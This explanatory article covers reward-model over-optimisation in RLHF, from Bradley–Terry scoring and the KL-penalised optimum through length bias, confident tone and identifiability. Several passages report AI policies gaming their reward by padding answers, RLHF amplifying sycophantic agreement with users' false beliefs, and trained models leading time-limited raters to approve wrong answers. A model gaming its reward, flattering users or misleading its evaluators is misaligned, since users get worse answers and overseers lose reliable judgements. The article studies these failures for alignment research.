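# Reward-model over-optimisation: telling reward for quality apart from reward for its proxies

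## Reward models, over-optimisation and the two kinds of feature

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Chatbot developers need one because no formula exists for a good condolence letter or a clear explanation of the tides, though most people who see two attempts side by side can say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those preferences into a training signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages: developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model so that its answers score highly. The language model being optimised is called the policy, and the same model before optimisation is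 the reference policy.

An answer can score highly because it has the features that make answers good, or because it has features that merely tend to accompany them. Length is the standard example of the second kind. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies, from the first uses of RLHF on language models up to this year, in which reward scores track length independently of content. It traces the pattern to the data, where long answers are slightly over-represented among the preferred ones, a skew that RLHF then amplifies. This matters little when the reward model only has to predict which of two ordinary answers a person will prefer, but it becomes a problem once someone trains a policy to raise the score.

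### From comparisons to scores

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength, and that a judge picks between two items with probabilities in proportion to their strengths. If r(A) is the logarithm of answer A's strength, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

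where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of three points 95%.

To train the reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. They then adjust the network to make the human choices in the dataset as probable as possible, which means reducing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers score the same, 0.05 if the chosen answer scores three points higher, and 3.05 if it scores three points lower.

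Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. The dataset records which answer won but not why. If raters chose the longer answer more often than not, a network that adds a little to the score for length will tend to have a lower loss than one that ignores length. The loss is the same whether the raters liked the length itself or what the extra sentences contained.

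### Optimising a policy against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the score the reward model gives. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected answers have a different distribution from the reference policy's. The KL divergence measures this difference in nats. It is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old.

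For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated directly. If we rank all the answers the reference policy might write by score, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a single draw is uniformly distributed on that scale, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1) at the point u. The average logarithm of that density is log n − (n−1)/n, the expression used by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It gives 1.8 nats for 16 draws, 5.9 for 1,000, and about 10 for 60,000, the most they tried. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the expression is an upper bound. The true divergence can be lower because, for example, a policy that always writes the same answer has zero divergence for any n.

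Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a check this can carry the policy a long way from the capable model it started as, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

maximise: average learned reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The developer picks β, and a smaller β leaves the policy more room to chase reward. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of answer y and π_ref(y) for the reference policy's. The objective is then −β times the average of

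log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β.

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β). Those products do not sum to one, so divide them by whatever constant Z makes them do so. The average is now a KL divergence between π and the distribution

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

minus log Z, which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions coincide, so π_opt is the optimum.

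The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by 2.7. With β = 0.2, the factor is 148. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays impossible. Real training runs only approach this optimum. The exponent includes the whole reward, whether it comes from quality or from proxies for quality.

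### True, gold and learned reward

People care about the true reward, which is how good an answer really is. Nobody observes it directly. Human raters give noisy and expensive evidence of it, and the learned reward (which many papers call the proxy reward) is a network's extrapolation from that evidence.

To study the gap between learned and true reward, Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human labels were too costly for the number of measurements they wanted. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, optimised policies against the small models, and graded the results with the large one, whose score is the gold reward. Over-optimisation is the stage at which raising the learned reward further no longer raises the true reward,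 or lowers it. In these experiments, the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the learned reward kept rising.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. If the 6-billion-parameter model favours long answers, longer answers count as better in the experiment.

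Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes them by what goes wrong. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does get better at earning the learned reward, but that reward was the wrong target.

### Why length predicts quality without producing it

The same small causal graph appears in most work on this subject. In this graph, informativeness affects both quality and length, because a more informative answer is better and also takes more words. Length itself has no effect on quality. Longer answers are therefore better on average, but padding a short answer does not improve it.

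*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives a causal diagram in which arrows run to the learned reward both from the factors that determine the true reward and from factors that do not, such as length or style. The arrow from length is the fault, because changing length alone then changes the score.

A reward model trained on plenty of data can still put weight on length because it estimates informativeness imperfectly, which makes length useful as additional evidence. If it could measure informativeness exactly, length would add no information. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this case. A hidden variable, user engagement, drives both the quality of the content and the length of the response, and the reward model observes quality with noise and length exactly. The fitted model puts weight on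 length, so padding an answer without changing its content raises its learned reward by that weight times the number of units added. The simulation sets the true effect of length to zero, so it shows how such a weight can arise but doesn't estimate how much of the weight in real reward models arises this way.

The reward model's weight on length is sensible for predicting choices between answers like those in the dataset. It becomes a mistake when something makes answers longer without making them more informative.

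A quality attribute is a feature that makes an answer better or worse when it changes and all else stays fixed. A proxy feature correlates with quality in the data but does not itself make an answer better. In the graph, informativeness is a quality attribute and length is a proxy feature. In practice, length is sometimes part of quality, since some questions need a long answer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length across the board can remove informative content. A feature that is sometimes part of quality and sometimes only a sign of it is partly informative. The same paper names agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be entangled with length.

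*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α lies between 0 and 1. Because the formula for the optimal policy uses the exponential of the reward, each answer's probability gets one multiplier for its quality and another for its spurious feature. The harm from the spurious multiplier depends on how s varies among answers of equal quality. In the paper's two-answer example, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

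### Four ways for a measure to fail

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four effects, each of which can arise when response length is a proxy for quality.

- Regressional: the score is quality plus error, so picking the highest-scoring answer also picks a large error, and an answer that scores well partly because it happens to be wordy is worse than its score suggests.
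- Extremal: optimisation pushes answers to lengths that the comparisons never covered, and a relation that held between 50 and 300 words fails at 3,000.
- Causal: someone acts on length directly, by padding, and so raises the score through a route that does not pass through informativeness.
- Adversarial: an agent with aims of its own knows that length scores well and makes the answers that serve its aims long, so that they get through.

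Regressional error alone does fairly little damage. For independent, normally distributed quality and error, Gao and colleagues show that the true reward still rises with the learned reward, by a fraction equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If quality and error vary equally, half of each gain in learned reward is real. The true reward never falls in this model, so they attribute the fall they measured mainly to extremal effects. They also saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. They did not expect adversarial effects from their GPT-3 models, which they thought were too weak to produce them, and they cautioned against extrapolating to stronger models.

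Sources use the term "causal Goodhart" differently. Gao and colleagues apply it to the informativeness-and-length graph even when the optimiser merely selects long answers. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for intervention. On their account, overlooking a shared cause while only selecting makes a regressional or extremal effect worse. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, suggests testing for causal Goodhart by checking whether the problem goes away when you sample a case where the proxy is already high instead of forcing the proxy up.

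In best-of-n, the longest of sixteen answers from the reference policy is probably more informative than the average one, because the reference policy was not trained to pad answers for reward. Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to pad. Selection can also favour padding, because the reference policy sometimes pads its answers, and with a large enough n the padded ones win. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that when a scorer rewards length without adequately checking correctness, weight updates can increase verbosity, selection can retain the verbose candidates, and prompt optimisation can add an instruction to elaborate. This can happen even when the policy has changed little, because the scorer may already be badly wrong about answers close to those of the starting policy. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective also only reweights answers that the reference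 policy could already write, so it counts as selection on the strict definition. Whether a method counts as selection therefore probably matters less than whether the extra words add content or padding.

### Testing a claim that the separation has worked

A developer might claim that a new reward model rewards quality and not its proxies. This may be quick to refute by padding a few hundred answers with empty sentences and checking whether their scores go up. Supporting the claim takes much more work, roughly in this order.

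1. Decide which features count as quality for the task. For length the answer can change from one prompt to the next.
2. Work out whether preference comparisons can settle the matter at all, that is, whether the contribution of each feature is identifiable: fixed uniquely by the available data, under stated assumptions, given enough of it.
3. Measure what the reward model responds to when one feature changes and the rest stay put.
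4. If it responds to a proxy, train it on edited pairs, which are two versions of an answer meant to differ in one named feature only.
5. Alternatively, or as well, try to separate quality from proxies inside the network.
6. Optimise a policy against the repaired reward model and see whether quality keeps rising along with the score, since the optimised policy will write answers that no earlier test contained.
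7. Work out in theory what hard optimisation does to whatever mixture remains in the reward.
8. Where the separation is incomplete, limit the optimisation, or collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes.
9. Weigh the results together and decide how much of the developer's claim they support.

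## Deciding which features count as quality

Developers have to decide which features count as quality before they can separate quality from its proxies. Papers on reward models are often unclear about this step because they use the word "causal" for three different effects. A feature can change the reward model's score, the label (which answer a human rater picks), or how good the answer is.

It is easy to test whether a feature changes the reward model's score by editing the answer and scoring it again. Testing whether it changes the label requires showing both versions to raters. Those same raters can't settle whether the feature changes how good the answer is, which requires some other standard, such as an answer key, an expert with no time limit, or an argument about what the answer is for.

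In the previous section's simulation, a more accurate reward model would put less weight on length, but greater accuracy helps only with features that the raters themselves ignore. If raters pick answers because they are flattering, then flattery is a real cause of the labels, and a reward model that recovers those causes perfectly will still reward it.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to endorse what the user believes even when the user is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data. It described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a regression to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so these labels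 reward both. The regression controls only for the features included in it, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that edits the answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a bias gets from the labels into the policy. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. For each pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they convert the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer to log-odds. The raters' bias on that prompt is the average of these log-odds, weighted by how often the reference policy writes each answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two answers' rewards. So if the model fits the raters' choices exactly, the bias equals the average learned reward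 of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If the model fits only roughly, this difference is still positive when the bias is positive and large compared with the misfit.

The size of each majority matters as well as the number of wins. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user in nine pairings out of ten, and only 5% prefer it in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.2 for each of the nine and −2.9 for the tenth. The average is about −0.1, so the reward model ends up favouring answers that correct the user.

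Optimisation then widens the gap in behaviour. If p is the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with the false belief, gentle optimisation raises that share by about

p(1 − p) × (reward gap) / β,

where β is the weight on the KL penalty. Say the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing answers all score one point above correcting ones. The exact optimum agrees 40% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.2. A reference policy that never agrees with the false belief has p = 0, and there is nothing to amplify.

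To see how often real reward models have such a gap, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a hesitant suggestion of the wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling with an ordinary policy made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

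Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a property of the preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their theory supports this, since it assumes a reward model with unlimited data. Their experiment supports it less well. A public reward model might score the agreeing answer higher because raters liked agreement or because the network couldn't identify the correct answer, and the measurement doesn't separate these causes. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because that person may share the misconception. If so, having somebody else label them would help, but they did not test this.

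*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's data and Community Alignment, with a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was right. This narrows the criticism of the labels, because agreement is partly informative about quality. The reward should not favour agreement with false claims, but detecting such agreement requires knowing that the claim is false.

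Asking users whether an answer flattered them is unlikely to help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them less biased.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers' own check found fewer.

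This is almost a clean example of a feature that affects the label without improving the answer, but the instruction changed more than the tone. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. They were also more often refusals, which the main analysis excluded. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality rating. The direction of influence is unclear, since good answers may simply strike people as confident. Assertiveness can still vary to some extent independently of quality. At the same rated quality, answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, because the two models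 differ in other ways.

Labels can also underweight features that nearly everyone would count as quality. In a separate experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error while another group gave the same answers a single overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's own material lowered it much less. A reward model fitted to these scores would penalise a false answer much less than a refusal.

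### Raters who run out of time

The gap between what looks right and what is right should be widest on hard tasks, because their answers take more effort to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks with known correct answers, which let them measure the true reward, the human verdict and the training reward separately. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and both were paid more for correct verdicts.

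For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model built for that kind of question and another against a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest unit tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the human verdicts changed a good deal.

| Setting | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
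|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first setting, raters did worse than chance. Their effort did not drop after RLHF. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF.

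In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training set-up for the reading task was badly broken. It cut the stories to a few hundred tokens, so in about 86–88% of cases the policy could not have worked out the answer. The reward models never saw the story and could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. In the re-runs, policies learned to give the same letter nearly every time. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, RLHF with the Chatbot Arena reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only that setting and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the set-up for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did no new training for that task.

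The reply removes most of the reason to think that ordinary RLHF would have produced those persuasive wrong answers to the reading questions, but the raters still approved about two-thirds of the ones they saw. A smaller result from Wen and colleagues is more useful for understanding what labels track. Human verdicts on programs correlated 0.59 with passing the two easiest tests and 0.49 with correctness. The raters mostly wrote a couple of simple tests themselves, so their labels measured whether a program passed simple tests.

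### Counterfactual invariance

Once somebody has decided that a feature should not count, there is a precise way to state the requirement. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from informal tests in which one swaps "tasty Mexican food" for "tasty Indian food" and expects a sentiment classifier to give the same result. Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

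f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases of probability zero. For a reward model, f is the score, and the condition says that the score stays put when only the proxy feature changes.

The definition doesn't specify which features to choose for Z. Veitch and colleagues say that the analyst has to judge whether a dependence is spurious, based on the intended use. In one of their examples, the task is to predict how helpful readers will find a product review, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment can't use the extra detail, because the same reviewer would have left it out if they had been lukewarm. Whether that is a loss depends on the reason for ignoring sentiment.

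Nobody observes X(z′), since each text exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive consequences of invariance that can be tested on ordinary data, for example that the predictions are statistically independent of Z. Which consequence applies depends on how the data arose, and imposing the wrong one can discard useful information. Satisfying the right one is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

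Length is an example of how the wrong condition does damage. In the previous section's causal graph, informativeness makes answers longer, so a score that depended on informativeness alone would correlate with length across answers, even though it would be invariant to padding. Forcing that correlation to zero would penalise informativeness. Nobody can lengthen an answer without changing something else about it, so invariance to length is a clear requirement only if it specifies what the extra words are. For most purposes, that means invariance to padding.

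### Length as the disputed case

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, set somewhat above the starting model's average. A panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, compared each trained policy with its starting model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

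| Data | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Rise in learned reward not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 2% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 53% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 27% |

The length-only reward reproduced six of the eight points gained on WebGPT and all of the gain on the other two datasets. The last column comes from a separate analysis that grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the learned reward rose within each band. On WebGPT the reward hardly rose within bands, and nearly all of the improvement in score came from longer answers.

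Another of the experiments suggests that the judges did not merely reward word count, though they may favour long answers and RLHF may have taught these models little besides verbosity. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than those of the length-only policy, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training cut the gain from six points to three on WebGPT and from fourteen to one on RLCD. They hypothesise that the penalty rules out repetitive filler, which is improbable under the starting model, so the policy reaches the target length by describing things more fully. If that is right, the length reward worked as a crude instruction to say more, and some of the added text was informative.

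They also balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203), and the judges preferred it to the standard RLHF policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted held-out preferences with 52.6% accuracy, down from 61.5% and barely better than chance. Length may have been a real sign of quality there, or the original reward model may have learned little else.

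Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained models with length as the only reward for up to 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas Singhal and colleagues had stopped after at most 400. They used an open 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. It rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept climbing. A penalty for repeated phrases made the fall smaller, and multiplying in a measure of the answer's relevance to the question removed the drastic drop.

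The version that worked most reliably used different rewards for open-ended and closed questions. For open-ended questions, such as how to make a good first impression, the reward was length times relevance times non-repetition. For closed questions, such as how many films a franchise has, similarity to a reference answer replaced length. Relevance alone did not raise the gold reward, so length was contributing something, at least as measured by a gold model that may itself be biased towards long answers. These results fit the view that length is partly informative, in that more words help up to a point if the question needs them and they are relevant.

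### Who writes the list

A practitioner can write the list of quality attributes and proxies by hand. Hosking and colleagues' ten error types are such a list, and Kim and Seo's reward is another, with formulas attached. Anyone can read a handwritten list and disagree with it, which is an advantage. But its author has to assume that it is complete enough, because nothing protects the reward from a proxy that nobody named. For example, assertiveness is not among the ten error types, yet it distorted the marking of one of them.

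Rating each attribute separately doesn't solve the problem either. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different prompt. These deserved low marks for relevance, but crowdworkers also marked them down for factual accuracy, which the mismatch didn't affect. Their overall impression of an answer had influenced their ratings of its individual attributes.

An entry on the list also needs a detector. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. With the notation used here,

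λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀),

where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over its correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the earlier example of a constant one-point gap, λ comes to exactly one point. They have not tested this penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The formula assumes that something can reliably tell agreement from neutrality, and a policy under optimisation will tend to find whatever that detector misses.

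A language model can write the list of attributes instead, as in Crome, a method of training on edited pairs. This makes it practical to use different attributes for different prompts, which seems necessary for length. But the developer then relies on the language model's judgement of quality, which may come from the same kind of human preferences whose biases the list is meant to correct. The developer can check some of the language model's decisions by hand. Kim and Seo used GPT-4 to sort questions into open-ended and closed, and agreed with about 83% of its decisions on a sample of 100. When a closed question is wrongly sorted as open-ended, their reward gives the policy more for a longer answer.

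The remaining choice is to identify proxies by a statistical property instead of a list. Veitch and colleagues' results on changing data suggest comparing datasets that share the same causal relations between text and label but differ in their accidental associations, then keeping the features whose relation to the label is stable. Such a test might well exclude length, but it might keep confident tone if raters everywhere trust it, because tone would then be a stable cause of the labels. Another option is to call a feature spurious only relative to an audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers on which developers test the reward model, which leaves the decision to whoever assembles that set.

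## What preference comparisons can and cannot settle

Suppose a developer has decided that informativeness counts as quality and padding does not. Human choices between answers may still not reveal which of the two earned the raters' approval. Take a training set in which every relevant fact costs exactly 50 words, so an answer with one more fact is 50 words longer. One reward function gives a point for each fact, and another gives a point for every 50 words. They assign every training pair the same difference in score, so under the Bradley–Terry formula they have the same loss. So does every reward of the form

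r = w × facts + (1 − w) × words/50,

whatever the weight w. With w = 2 the reward even penalises length, because each fact earns two points and its 50 words cost one. A million more pairs of the same kind would leave w as open as ten did.

The training set has no pair in which one answer is a padded version of the other, with the same facts and 50 extra words. Comparing such a pair would settle the value of w, because raters should pick the padded version 73% of the time if w = 0, half the time if w = 1, and 27% of the time if w = 2.

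In real data, length doesn't track the number of facts exactly, which helps a little. An answer with one more fact but only 40 more words should win 73% of the time under the reward for facts and 69% under the reward for length. Telling those rates apart by two standard errors takes roughly 500 votes on such pairs, and the comparison only works if raters follow the logistic formula closely. If raters never made mistakes, every win rate would be 0% or 100%, and both rewards would fit perfectly as long as the more informative answer was always longer.

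### What unlimited comparisons would fix

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of a reward function remains undetermined even with infinite data. In their setting, an agent moves through a sequence of states and earns a reward at each step, and a rater compares segments of its behaviour. How much of the reward function these comparisons determine depends on the rater.

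- If the rater compares every possible stretch, however short, and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the comparisons fix the reward of every step that can occur.
- If the rater compares only complete sequences, credit can also move between steps. A bonus for entering a state and an equal charge for leaving it cancel out over the sequence, apart from a constant. Steps that the agent can never reach can have any reward at all.
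- If the rater never errs, the comparisons give only an order. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes nothing, and in some environments much larger distortions also leave the order intact.

Random errors therefore help in theory, because their frequency can be used to estimate the size of the gap between the options being compared. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

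A reward model for a chatbot scores whole answers, so credit cannot move between steps. The scores can still shift by a constant, which can differ for each prompt if raters only compare answers to the same prompt. These constants don't change the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Each one multiplies the weights of all answers to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by that prompt's Z. The constants do matter if a developer keeps every answer that scores above a fixed threshold, such as 4, across all prompts.

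Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmful if two rewards that fit the same data can lead to different results in the intended use. When the reward is used to optimise a policy, ambiguity about the prompt constants is harmless. Ambiguity about whether the reward is for facts or for words is harmful, because a policy optimised for words will pad its answers.

Their theorems look more hopeful than the opening example because the theorems assume comparisons between all possible sequences, which would include padded answers. They say that if the comparisons came from one set of situations and the policy operates in a very different set, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning which of the many functions that fit the comparisons it tends to select.

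### Treating each pair as an experiment

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) set out the conditions for predicting choices on unlabelled pairs. They treat a prompt with its two answers as a treatment, as in a drug trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. Each rater has a potential choice for every pair they might have seen, but the data include only the choice for the pair they did see. Three assumptions connect the potential choices to the recorded ones.

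- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice that the rater would make on that pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give no example of a failure, but one would occur if the choice depended on something the data omit, such as how long the rater had.
- Unconfoundedness: which pair a rater sees is unrelated to the choices they would make. This fails when users write their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like detailed answers more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices may credit the jargon with an appeal it lacks for everyone else.
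- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. No dataset of text comes close.

If all three held, the average label on a pair would equal the average choice raters would make if assigned that pair. Applying the inverse logistic function to that average would then give the difference in reward between the two answers.

Positivity cannot realistically hold for whole texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency means that some list of features captures everything that affects the reward. Latent positivity, or overlap, means that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. Under these assumptions, a model can predict the preference for a new pair from earlier pairs with the same features.

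Ordinary data make both conditions hard to meet. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant features, so a network has to learn them from the text. If it misses one that matters, it assigns that feature's effect to the features that occur with it. Overlap is limited because some features tend to occur together. For example, complete answers are rarely brief, and questions about work tend to get formal answers. The different combinations of features also have to occur within each kind of prompt, because the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story.

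They tested how much poor overlap hurts a reward model, using UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers have separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined a reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, used it to label pairs of answers, and built four training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. The reward model was a small network on top of fixed features from Llama 3 8B, and it was not given the scores. They tested it on new pairs like those in training, and on pairs where each answer scored higher on one of the two measures.

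| Correlation between the marks in training | Accuracy, pairs like those in training | Accuracy, pairs where the marks conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs were harder even with no correlation, probably because the two marks partly cancel and leave a smaller gap to detect. Correlation therefore accounts only for the increase in the difference between the columns, from about 5 points to about 10. Ordinary test accuracy barely reflected this increase. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

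Pairs in which the two marks agree give almost no information about their relative weight, since any positive weights predict the same winner. If the differences in marks are normally distributed, the share of pairs in which they conflict is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. This gives half of all pairs at ρ = 0, 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the reward stays identifiable in this experiment because a few informative pairs remain, though finding the weights takes many more labels. The opening example has no informative pairs, so no number of labels is enough to find the weights.

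### When raters do not look closely

Good coverage would still leave the question of what a label measures. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater who has limited attention. Write g for the true difference in quality between answers A and B, as the rater would judge it after full deliberation. The log-odds that the rater picks A are

d + a × g,

where a is the attention the rater gives to the difference, never below zero, and d is a default, a lean towards one answer that has nothing to do with its quality. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting assumes a = 1 and d = 0 for every pair.

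Proposition 3 in Xing's paper says that choices alone cannot separate the three quantities. Say raters prefer A, the longer answer, about 60% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.4. All of these explanations fit exactly:

| Explanation | True gap g | Attention a | Default d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but the reason is hard to notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
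| The answers are equally good and raters lean towards length | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B is better, and the lean towards length outweighs it | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The proof is one substitution. For any true rewards and any attention levels, the model reproduces the choices if d for each pair is set to the observed log-odds minus a × g. Asking ten thousand more raters about this pair would measure the 60% more precisely but would not rule out any of the rows.

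The proposition's second part covers raters known to have no defaults. The majority on each pair then favours the better answer, so only the first two rows remain possible, but the size of the gap is still undetermined. An even split doesn't show whether either answer is better, since the answers could be equal or the raters' attention could be zero.

This result is strong partly because the model is so permissive. It gives every pair its own attention and default, and almost any model with that many free quantities would fit almost anything. If attention is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, Bradley–Terry fitting recovers the true rewards up to scale. Xing establishes that restrictions of this sort need a separate justification, because they can't be inferred from the choices. A Bayesian prior or a larger network can supply them only by adding an assumption, even if it isn't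 labelled as one.

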